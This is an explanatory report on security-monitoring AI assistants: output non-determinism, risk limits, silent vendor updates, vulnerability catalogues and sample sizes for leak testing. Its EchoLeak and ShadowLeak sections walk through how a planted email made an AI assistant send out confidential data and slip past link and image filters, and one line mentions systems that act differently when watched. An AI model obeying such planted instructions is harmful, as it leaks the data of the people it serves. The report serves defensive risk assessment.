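# Security Monitoring of Non-Deterministic AI Systems and Model Drift from Vendor Updates

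## Vulnerabilities, varying outputs and risk appetite

Security monitoring means continually checking the software an organization runs for weaknesses and signs of attack. For ordinary software, it centers on vulnerabilities, which are specific flaws that an attacker can use to break a security rule and that someone can in principle fix and check. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Much of a security team's routine work is comparing that catalogue with the software on the organization's machines.

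Software built on large language models fits this routine badly. An AI assistant may read a company's email, summarize its documents, send messages or run code. It is non-deterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input, so an attack on it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Often the organization rents a hosted model, which runs on a vendor's computers and is used over the internet, and the vendor can change the model without changing its name. The security team therefore has to judge how often the assistant fails and whether the organization can accept that rate, and this judgment may go out of date without anyone telling the team.

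### The ordinary vulnerability cycle

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the ordinary patch management cycle. The organization begins by inventorying its machines and programs, down to the version of each package and library inside them. It also follows feeds of newly published flaws, such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Souppaya and Scarfone reject the older practice of updating the inventory monthly or quarterly, because an outdated list misses machines that need attention.

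Suppose a new entry in the database lists versions 2.0 to 2.3 of a file-transfer program, and a scan finds version 2.2 on forty servers. The team now knows which servers have the flaw. The entry usually includes a severity score of up to 10, but the team must also consider how much the forty servers matter and whether attackers are already using the flaw. It can then accept the risk, reduce it, share it with someone else (an insurer, for instance) or avoid it by removing the program. Souppaya and Scarfone write that only a patch or a newer version eliminates the flaw completely without removing functionality, so the team usually installs a patch. It tests the patch first, confirms after installation that it has taken effect, and keeps checking that nobody has uninstalled it or restored an old copy of the program from a backup.

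All this rests on several assumptions that usually go unstated. The flaw has a specific location, such as a missing length check in one function of one library. It is reproducible, so anyone who sends the same malformed file to the same version gets the same crash. A patch fixes it, and a re-test can confirm the fix. The product changes only when its version number does, so a test result for version 2.4 still holds for that version next month.

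Some bugs in ordinary software depend on timing and appear once in a thousand runs, and some patches fix only part of a vulnerability. Engineers still treat these as defects with a cause in the code. Quetzalcoatl Contreras, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, notes that any deviation in a deterministic system is a problem to fix, while an AI model deviates as a matter of course. Contreras adds that traditional detection tools look for signatures, rules and known patterns, and are poorly suited to interpreting what a model does. A signature might be a string of bytes found in a known virus, but an attacker can phrase the same request to a model in a hundred ways in plain English, so there is no fixed string to match.

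Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, so that the model obeys the attacker. For example, an incoming email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the last invoice to an outside address. If the assistant complies, no one can trace the failure to a faulty line of code, because the behavior comes from billions of learned parameters. The same email may fail on a second try. The vendor can train the model to resist such instructions or filter its input, and either step may lower the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero.

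### Why the outputs vary

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the higher scores win out:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

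The serving software then draws the next token at random, using those probabilities as weights. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them chances of 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 88% and 12%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 62% and 38%. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software always takes the top-scoring token instead. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the result deterministic, "at least theoretically."

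The random draw is deliberate and easy to control, because programs generate their random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this source of variation from variation in the arithmetic, which no seed affects.

Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of a machine that keeps three digits and so stores the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds at every step, the order of the steps can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. In another of the company's demonstrations, a program added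 eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

Rounding explains how two runs could differ, but not why the order of additions would change between identical requests. When He's team multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, they got exactly the same bits each time. This result counts against the common explanation that graphics processors do many sums in parallel and combine them in whatever order their cores finish.

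They identify batching as the cause. A server with many customers processes their requests in groups to make better use of the hardware, and the size of each group depends on how busy the server is. The low-level arithmetic routines, called kernels, divide up the additions differently for small and large groups. With plenty of requests, each core can work through a whole sum. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits one long sum across several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, so a customer's answer depends very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

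The difference usually affects only the last digits and does not change the output. It matters when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives a sentence in which a rounding difference switches the next word from "eggs" to "butter." The rest of the text may then differ too, since every later token depends on the ones before it.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab took Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model whose weights are public, set the temperature to zero and sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City." The company then swapped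 in kernels rewritten to add numbers in the same order however many requests were processed together, a property it calls batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That demonstrates the cause clearly, but only on one model and one prompt. It is weaker evidence about how much the variation matters. A thousand-token answer has many chances for a near-tie between tokens, and eighty different texts need not make eighty different claims, since Queens, for example, is part of New York City. A security tester needs to know whether the variation ever changes a security outcome, for instance from ignoring a planted instruction to following it, and a biography prompt cannot show that. The variation does affect more than wording, however. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found variation at temperature zero in final answers and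 generated code as well as in raw text.

The fix also slows the server. In the company's own trial with a smaller Qwen model on one graphics processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single deterministic request can slow all the others processed with it. Eleven simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens a second, but when one of them required deterministic output, the whole group had to pass through the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

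Engineers are reducing the loss of speed that comes with making outputs repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is more than the task requires, and gets repeatable outputs largely through how it schedules requests. The open-source serving program vLLM has a batch-invariant setting, and its rival SGLang has an optional deterministic mode. An organization that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts some loss of speed. A customer of a hosted model can get them only if the vendor offers them.

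### What a repeatable test leaves open

Suppose the vendor does offer them. The team sends its assistant the email with the hidden line about the invoice, and the assistant ignores the line. Repeating the test a thousand times will now give the same result and add nothing to what the first run showed.

However, the attacker can vary that email by rewording the instruction, translating it, putting it in a table or moving it below the signature. Each version is a new input, and the model's response to one does not determine its response to the next. Removing randomness means that the model either always fails or never fails on a given input. The assistant's safety depends on the failure rate over all the inputs an attacker might try, which removing randomness does not change.

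Ordinary software also fails on some inputs and not on others, but an engineer who finds a missing length check can state which inputs trigger the failure (perhaps every file name over 255 characters) and test on either side of that boundary. Nobody can yet write such a rule for the emails that will hijack a language model, so testers have to rely on samples.

Determinism can even help the attacker slightly, because a wording that works once will work every time the rest of the input stays the same, whereas with random sampling it may work only now and then. Repeatable outputs also help the defender by making incidents easier to reconstruct and changes easier to see. If a fixed input starts to give a new answer, something in the system has changed. The change may be harmless, since Thinking Machines Lab notes that a computation that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result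 on other hardware or with another software version.

### Risk appetite and risk limits

If a system fails some fraction of the time, the people accountable for the organization as a whole have to decide what failure rate is tolerable. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), another NIST publication, defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk, in broad terms, that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of the organization's mission. It defines risk tolerance more specifically, as "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives," and refers to the two together as risk limits.

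Their examples show how a broad statement becomes a number. A retailer's leaders want as few interruptions as possible on customer-facing websites. The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A government agency wants its most important systems protected from known vulnerabilities, and the matching tolerance requires the agency to patch critical flaws (those with a severity score of 10) within 14 days of discovery.

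The agency's rule belongs to the vulnerability cycle. It depends on a catalogued flaw, a score and a patch, and it allows up to two weeks of exposure. The retailer's rule sets how much failure is acceptable, over what population and for how long, whatever the cause, and it works without a catalogued flaw, a score or a patch. A rule for a language model has to be more like the retailer's.

Financial regulators use these terms a little differently. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, drops "tolerance" for simplicity in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). It defines risk appetite as the overall level and types of risk that an institution will assume to reach its objectives, and risk limits as the quantitative measures that divide this risk among business lines and kinds of risk. The limits should be specific,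 measurable and "frequency-based," and the institution should monitor them regularly. The term "risk limit" suits a failure rate best because it describes a measurable threshold that puts risk appetite into practice.

For the email assistant, a limit might be that it carries out a planted instruction in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts across an agreed set of attacks. Statistical analysis can determine how many clean test runs are needed to support that claim. The limit must specify its denominator, because one failure per thousand attacks is very different from one per thousand emails. It must also account for the consequences of failure. Quinn and colleagues have the practitioner combine likelihood with impact before comparing the exposure with the tolerance. A failure rate that is acceptable for a tool whose drafts a person reads before sending could be far too high for one that can pay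 invoices.

The FSB adds two requirements that are relevant to hosted models, though it wrote them for banks and insurers long before such models existed. An institution should not set its limits strictly by comparison with its peers, which is a reason not to adopt a vendor's published attack rate as its own limit. The framework should also cover activities outside the institution's direct control, including those of outsourcing suppliers.

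### What can change after the test

A measured failure rate applies to one system and one range of inputs, and either can change. Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, if customers start writing in another language or attackers adopt a new technique, the failure rate can rise even though the model has not changed. Model drift is a change over time in how the model behaves. With a hosted model, the main concern is change caused by the vendor. A silent update is an update that affects the behavior of a deployed AI system and that its vendor does not publicly disclose.

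Data drift and vendor changes call for different responses. Data drift means that the team's tests no longer resemble the inputs the assistant receives in use, so the team should write new tests. After a vendor's change, the old tests may still be good, but their results are out of date and the team should rerun them. A team can often tell the two cases apart by rerunning a fixed set of test inputs at intervals. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the system has changed. If they hold steady while failures in live use increase, a change in the inputs is the more likely cause. The team must also rule out its own changes, such as a new tool or a new folder of documents that the assistant can search.

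An alias is a model name that the vendor may point to a newer version at any time, and a snapshot is a version with a fixed identifier that the vendor intends to leave unchanged. If a vendor sold a model as both "assistant-large" and "assistant-large-2026-03-01," the first would be the alias and the second the snapshot. Customers reach either one through an endpoint, an address at which one provider serves one named model. Several providers may serve the same open model at different endpoints, each using its own hardware and settings.

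The dated name in that example may not cover everything that shapes an answer, even though it looks like a software version number. A deployed model sits inside several layers, and the vendor can change each separately.

| Layer | What it is | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that turn an input into scores for the next token | Further training can alter any behavior, including how readily the model follows planted instructions |
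| Numerical precision | The number of digits the server keeps when it stores and multiplies those numbers | Fewer digits make serving cheaper and shift the scores slightly, so near-ties may fall the other way |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads ahead of the user's text | One new sentence can loosen or tighten what the assistant agrees to do |
| Filters | Separate checks on what enters and leaves the model | Attacks that the old filter stopped may reach a model that has not changed at all |
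| Routing | The rule that sends a request to a particular model or machine | Some requests may go to a smaller or newer model under the same name |
| Default settings | Values such as the temperature, where the customer has not set them | Outputs may become more or less varied, and rare failures more or less frequent |

Contreras's list for ISACA is longer and includes load balancers, gateways and logging systems. Under its division of responsibility, a customer who buys AI as a service leaves most of the model's side to the vendor and manages the surrounding IT services itself. The customer therefore cannot inspect most of the layers in the table.

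*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Most changes of this kind will have a smaller effect. Still, a vendor could fully keep its promise about a snapshot's weights and deliver a system that performs differently on a customer's tests.

In ordinary patch management, vendor-side change counts as a benefit. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend managed services over installed software where feasible, and they list this as a way of sharing risk because the service provider handles the patching. The vendor of a hosted model may likewise block an attack overnight, but its changes may also make a blocked attack work again. External monitoring suggests that vendors do change models without notice.

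### The state of practice in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, examines how far organizations have come in watching for this. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 experts from industry, universities and civil society, and one with 157 attendees. Staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme.

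The result is six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system. Security monitoring looks for exposure to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring checks the system against laws and standards. The last category covers large-scale impacts on society.

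Rao and colleagues list the lack of performance baselines and thresholds among the functionality gaps. Workshop attendees asked whether anyone had established a baseline, meaning a measurement of how the system behaved at a known time, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A deviation threshold differs from a risk limit. If the limit is 1% and the baseline was 0.2%, a new reading of 0.6% is still acceptable, but the rate has tripled and someone should find out why.

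Placing baselines under functionality has a drawback for security teams. An update could make an assistant easier to hijack without making its summaries worse, and a baseline built on summary quality would not show the change. Under security, Rao and colleagues list only one specific challenge, detecting deceptive behavior by systems that act differently when watched. They treat most other security problems, such as how to report flaws and incidents, as common to all six categories.

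Workshop attendees also described this difficulty. One said it was a struggle to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure that new features comply with policy before they go live. Another said that recording uncertainty in monitoring was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." Attendees also asked how often to monitor and what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly.

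This evidence about what practitioners find hard comes from notes on unrecorded discussions, and the literature review stops at June 2025. Rao and colleagues did not count how many organizations have baselines, so their report does not establish how common the gap is. It does show that practitioners had no agreed method, even for something as basic as where to report a problem. One attendee said, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities? Unclear still."

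## EchoLeak: an AI flaw handled as an ordinary vulnerability

Some failures of AI systems are already handled as ordinary vulnerabilities. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, by sending an email to an employee. The team named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it, assigned it CVE-2025-32711 and published a notice in June.

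### How the data got out

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, then passing the question and the most relevant passages to a language model. An outsider cannot log in to Copilot but can send email to the mailbox it searches. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

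Microsoft had trained a filter to detect prompt injection, but the attacker's email passed because it read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI. When the recipient later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. The recipient's browser then tried to load the image, and the request carried the information out of the company.

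Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in some less common formats. The Copilot page could load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything. The employee still had to use Copilot, and Copilot's search had to retrieve the email. Ravia explains how an attacker could make Copilot more likely to retrieve it but gives no success rate.

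The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any file that Copilot had retrieved. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented it. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft made its first repairs in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of anyone using the flaw against them. Customers could do little to check the second statement, because their own networks would have recorded the attack as a browser contacting a Microsoft service.

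### The catalogue entry

The CVE record, reproduced in the public database GCVE (2025), has the same form as an entry for a flaw in a file-transfer program. It names a product and a vendor, and describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection." It has a hyphen where an ordinary entry would list the affected versions, and a tag marks the product as an "exclusively-hosted-service."

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both rated it as a network attack that is simple to carry out, needs no account and exposes a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. The scoring system has no field for how often an attack works. The closest is "attack complexity,"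 which can only be low or high.

A third number shows how poorly the usual tools fit a hosted product. Security teams often rank flaws by an automatic estimate of the chance that someone will exploit them in the next 30 days. On November 16, 2026, the estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws, even though Microsoft had finished its repair 18 months earlier. A team that sorted its work by this estimate would put EchoLeak near the top of its list but could do nothing about it.

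The flaw's classification is also unsettled. The catalogue of weakness types that accompanies the CVE system has an entry for prompt injection (CIRCL's copy of *CWE-1427*), but the EchoLeak record does not use it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under command injection, while the current record lists it under a broader class of injection flaws. The catalogue's guidance, in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, is that a different class may suit cases where the instructions come from an untrusted third party, as they did here. Searching the catalogue by type is therefore an unreliable way to count prompt-injection flaws.

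A few years earlier, EchoLeak might not have received a CVE number. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a 2019 change to the CVE program's rules allowed numbers for cloud flaws that required customers or others in the industry to act, and Microsoft assigned them on that basis. EchoLeak required no action from anyone outside Microsoft. Microsoft announced a broader policy in June 2024, in *Toward greater transparency* (2024). TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes its commitment to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers have anything to install. Customers learned of EchoLeak through the CVE catalogue because Microsoft had chosen to publish such flaws.

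The notice was still easy to overlook. Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month, and the EchoLeak notice came out the day after. In *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*, the security company Sophos mentions EchoLeak but leaves it out of the month's totals. Sophos also omits EchoLeak from its list of the month's flaws that its products can detect.

### Which assumptions held

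The ordinary vulnerability cycle is designed for flaws that have a specific location. EchoLeak involved two such flaws that an engineer can find and correct. The link filter missed certain formats, and the approved Teams service would pass requests to an outside server. Ravia describes the attack as a chain of traditional and AI vulnerabilities with prompt injection at its core, but the prompt injection has no specific location. The model followed instructions in a text it was reading, as it does when an employee asks it to carry out the steps in a memo.

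The flaw was reproducible enough for Aim Labs to build a working demonstration and for Microsoft to accept it. This is a weaker standard than that met by a bug that crashes a program every time it opens the same file, but some attacks of this kind are very reliable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a connected Gmail account. Its finders reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests.

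A team could not find EchoLeak by comparing the catalogue with its inventory. Copilot's vulnerable parts ran on Microsoft's servers, where a customer's scanner could not inspect them, and the record had no version number to match. A customer could learn at most that it used Copilot. In the case of ShadowLeak, network monitoring might not have helped either, because the outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers and could be missing from the customer's logs.

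Microsoft patched the reported path but did not explain in its notice what changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. These changes make it harder for data to leave, but the model can still follow instructions in the content it reads, so an attacker who finds another way to extract data can try again.

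Later notices show that outsiders could still get data out of Copilot by injection after Microsoft had closed the EchoLeak path. Four months after EchoLeak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covered another command-injection flaw in Copilot that let outsiders obtain information, also scored 9.3. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes one more in nearly the same words. The descriptions are too short to show whether these attacks worked as EchoLeak did.

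A customer could not confirm the fix with a scanner, because there was no installed version to check. The customer could have sent itself the published attack, but a failed attempt would have shown only that this wording did not work that day. The customer would not know whether the link filter, the image rule or the prompt-injection filter had stopped it, or whether Copilot's search had not retrieved the email.

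The product also changed without a new version number. Microsoft altered Copilot in April and May but didn't announce the repair until June, so the fix was a silent update for several weeks. The delay was reasonable because an early announcement could have helped attackers. But customers had no way of knowing that any tests they had run on Copilot in March were out of date by June.

This undermines the usual way of measuring a security team's performance. A Copilot customer with the 14-day patching rule from NIST's example would have recorded perfect compliance, because the flaw was fixed before the customer heard of it. But the customer's data had been exposed for about four months after Aim Labs discovered the flaw, and for an unknown time before that.

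For a comparison with installed software, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a flaw from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building AI agents. A crafted prompt could run code on the agent's computer without the human approval that the package was supposed to require. The entry lists versions before 0.8.5 as affected and recommends upgrading. The attack goes through a language model, but the error is in a specific piece of code on the customer's machine, so a scanner can find the old version and confirm the new one. The difficulties with EchoLeak came partly from the model and partly from Copilot being a hosted service.

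### Whether a model's behavior is a vulnerability

Nobody seriously disputes that EchoLeak was a vulnerability, but people disagree about whether the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email should count as one on its own.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions on whether AI flaws are ordinary vulnerabilities. The first is that if a command leaks private data, the vendor has a vulnerability and should pay to fix it, whether the command went through a database or a language model. The second is that flaws in rules learned from data differ from flaws in code a person wrote, so reporting and repair have to change.

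CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave an early version of the second argument in its 2022 report *Securing AI*. It identified four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from ordinary ones:

- Patches are harder to make. They often close only part of the hole, and they may be expensive or make the system perform worse.
- Many systems may be inherently vulnerable, because the vendor cannot or will not patch them.
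- A vulnerability can be specific to one user, since many systems adapt to the person or organization using them.
- Demonstration attacks are less useful in practice, because they tend to be brittle and often fail.

EchoLeak supports the first of these and counts against the last. Microsoft closed one path and left the underlying behavior, much as CSET would have predicted. But the attack was neither brittle nor confined to a laboratory, and ShadowLeak worked every time. CSET wrote before companies connected language models to their email, when much of the research was about altered images that fooled a classifier. It also expected responsibility for fixes to move from vendors toward users, but with a hosted assistant the vendor made the whole repair, and users only had to decide whether to keep using the product.

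In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more specific argument about prompt injection, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into a form on a website, and the website pastes it into a query, so the database runs the attacker's text as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

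David C argues that language models do not distinguish instructions from data, because they process both as one stream of tokens. Developers can label the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight or filter it beforehand, but these measures only add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

He suggests that security teams think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy." A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce how often a language model gets confused and how much damage results. He recommends limits enforced outside the model, regardless of its output, and logs detailed enough to reveal failed attempts. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk,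 he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

One rule he favors is that a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is reading. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outside sender has no access to the company's files. It would also stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's email with the contract in the company's records, which is the sort of task people buy it for. The rule protects the data but makes the product less useful, and a company could reasonably adopt or reject it.

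NVIDIA uses the same comparison with SQL to reach a different conclusion. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, it points out that when SQL injection succeeds, the database is working as designed and the fault lies with the application that passed it the query. It argues that a CVE should likewise go to the application around a model, not to the model itself. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security rule, and whether a CVE would help users find and fix a problem in that particular model. It thinks the answer is almost always no, because all models are susceptible to hostile inputs. It makes an exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, since poisoning produces a specific file with a reproducible fault.

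NVIDIA publishes its own models and has an interest in keeping them out of the catalogue, but its argument is reasonable. An entry reading "this model sometimes obeys planted instructions" would apply to every model and could never be closed. The EchoLeak record fits NVIDIA's rule because it names Copilot rather than GPT-4, the OpenAI model Copilot used. But a model left out of the catalogue can still behave unsafely, so someone has to measure its behavior, and a company will not learn about it from the CVE feed alone.

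The outcome test works well for deciding whether a vendor should accept a report. David C's argument matters more once the vendor announces a fix, because it gives customers a reason to treat the fix as only reducing the risk and to keep testing.

### Which reports vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, with data up to August 2025, and found no public channel for reporting such flaws at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws, although the share was 48% among model providers.

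Policies were most likely to put a flaw in scope when they described it by its result. Unauthorized data access was in scope in all nine mentions, and broken authorization in all eight. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, and jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its own safety rules, in only 3 of 11. These counts are small, and a policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. The developer of the coding tool Cursor, for example, has fixed prompt-injection flaws under a policy that does not mention them. Still, the pattern favors describing a flaw by its outcome. A researcher who reports "I can read another customer's files" has a better chance of being in scope than one who reports the same attack as a trick played on the model.

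Seven vendors excluded some attacks as expected model behavior, and eight wanted more evidence of harm. Two excluded problems that they could not patch. OpenAI's policy, for instance, describes model security issues as unsuited to a bounty program because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Five excluded flaws that, in Meta's words, "cannot consistently be reproduced."

That last requirement makes sense for ordinary software, where a report that nobody can reproduce is often a mistake, but with a language model it may screen out real attacks. An injection that works once in fifty attempts could fail a vendor's check several times in a row and still be useful to an attacker who can send fifty emails.

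### The CVE program and Red Hat's scale

The CVE program has moved toward treating these flaws as problems in applications. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for October 1, the program's AI working group had drafted a playbook on when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE number. The draft covered prompt injection, and the group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members asked for clearer guidance on telling a vulnerability from a general weakness.

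By mid-2026 the program also had a more pressing concern, the growing volume of reports from AI tools that find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. At a July forum on these tools, participants discussed how to check, number and repair the reported vulnerabilities, and stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk (CVE Program, 2026). The extra volume makes the catalogue less likely to include general tendencies of models, which would add entries that nobody can close.

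Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has gone further than most vendors by publishing a severity scale for the AI models it supplies. The company counts a weakness as a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component.

| Rating | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker can easily read, change or delete other users' data, or act with their privileges, without any action by the user |
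| Important | The same kinds of harm, but the user has to do something for the attack to succeed |
| Moderate | An attacker can make the model unavailable, or take other users' data from it without authorization |
| Low | An attacker can poison the model through further training, so that it produces wrong or malicious data |

Unexpected behavior that does none of this, such as producing harmful content, counts as an "AI safety" issue, which Red Hat does not classify as a vulnerability.

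EchoLeak would probably be rated critical under this wording if Copilot were a Red Hat model. The scale follows the outcome view and gives security teams a familiar label. Like the scores in the EchoLeak record, though, it doesn't include a failure rate. The closest criterion is "easily exploited", so a model that leaked data on every second attempt could receive the same rating as one that leaked on every two-hundredth.

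## A worked example: testing an assistant against a stated risk limit

An organization that has set a risk limit must measure the failure rate itself. In this invented example, an insurer's assistant answers customers' questions about their policies and claims in about 100,000 conversations a month. It reads claim files, which also contain internal notes, such as a claims handler's suspicion of fraud or the sum the insurer expects to pay. The insurer's leaders accept that at most 0.5% of conversations may reveal these notes to customers.

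### From a statement to a limit

The security team has to make four decisions before it can test that sentence: what counts as revealing a note, what to divide the count by, what period to measure and how sure it needs to be of the result.

| Element | The insurer's choice | What another choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The assistant quotes or paraphrases a staff-only note, so that the customer could learn what it says | If only exact quotation counted, the assistant could paraphrase a fraud suspicion without breaking the limit |
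| Rate | Conversations with at least one such event, divided by all customer conversations | Dividing by messages would make the same leaks look several times rarer |
| Period | One calendar month | Over a year, a very bad week could disappear among good ones |
| Confidence | 95%: if the true rate is at or above the limit, the team wrongly reports compliance at most 5% of the time | A lower level needs fewer reviews and lets more bad months pass |

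The leak rate that the limit allows depends on which conversations are counted in the denominator. If the assistant opens a claim file in only 20,000 of the 100,000 conversations, the 500 leaks allowed each month amount to 2.5% of the conversations in which a leak was possible. The leaders may have thought they were agreeing to something stricter. Either denominator is acceptable, as long as they know which one they have approved.

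The confidence level also means that the team has to prove the assistant is within the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's failure rate in the same way, assuming that the rate is at or above the limit until the data rule this out. If the team instead assumed compliance until someone proved otherwise, it could pass every month by reviewing almost nothing.

### How many conversations to review

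Suppose reviewers read a random sample of the month's conversations and find no leaks. If the true rate were 0.5%, each conversation would be clean with probability 0.995, and n in a row would be clean with probability 0.995ⁿ. The team can report compliance once that probability is down to 5%:

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

The number hardly depends on the size of the service. An assistant with a million conversations a month would also need 598 clean reviews.

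The rule of three approximates n as 3 ÷ p, which gives 600 here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Conversely, after n clean reviews, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

Now suppose the reviewers find two leaks in 1,000 conversations. The observed rate is 0.2%, well under the limit, but the sample does not yet show compliance. The team needs an upper bound, meaning the highest true rate at which a result this good would still turn up 5% of the time. It finds the bound by adding the probabilities of no leaks, one leak and two leaks, and solving for p:

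(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² = 0.05

With n = 1,000 the answer is about 0.63%, which is over the limit. With n = 1,500 it is 0.42%, so two leaks in 1,500 conversations do show compliance.

The usual formula for error bars would have passed the smaller sample. It takes the observed rate and adds 1.645 standard errors:

0.2% + 1.645 × √(0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.43%

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small AI evaluations and found the error bars too narrow. With 100 questions, error bars that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When a model makes no errors, the error bar has zero width, which wrongly implies that its true error rate is known exactly.

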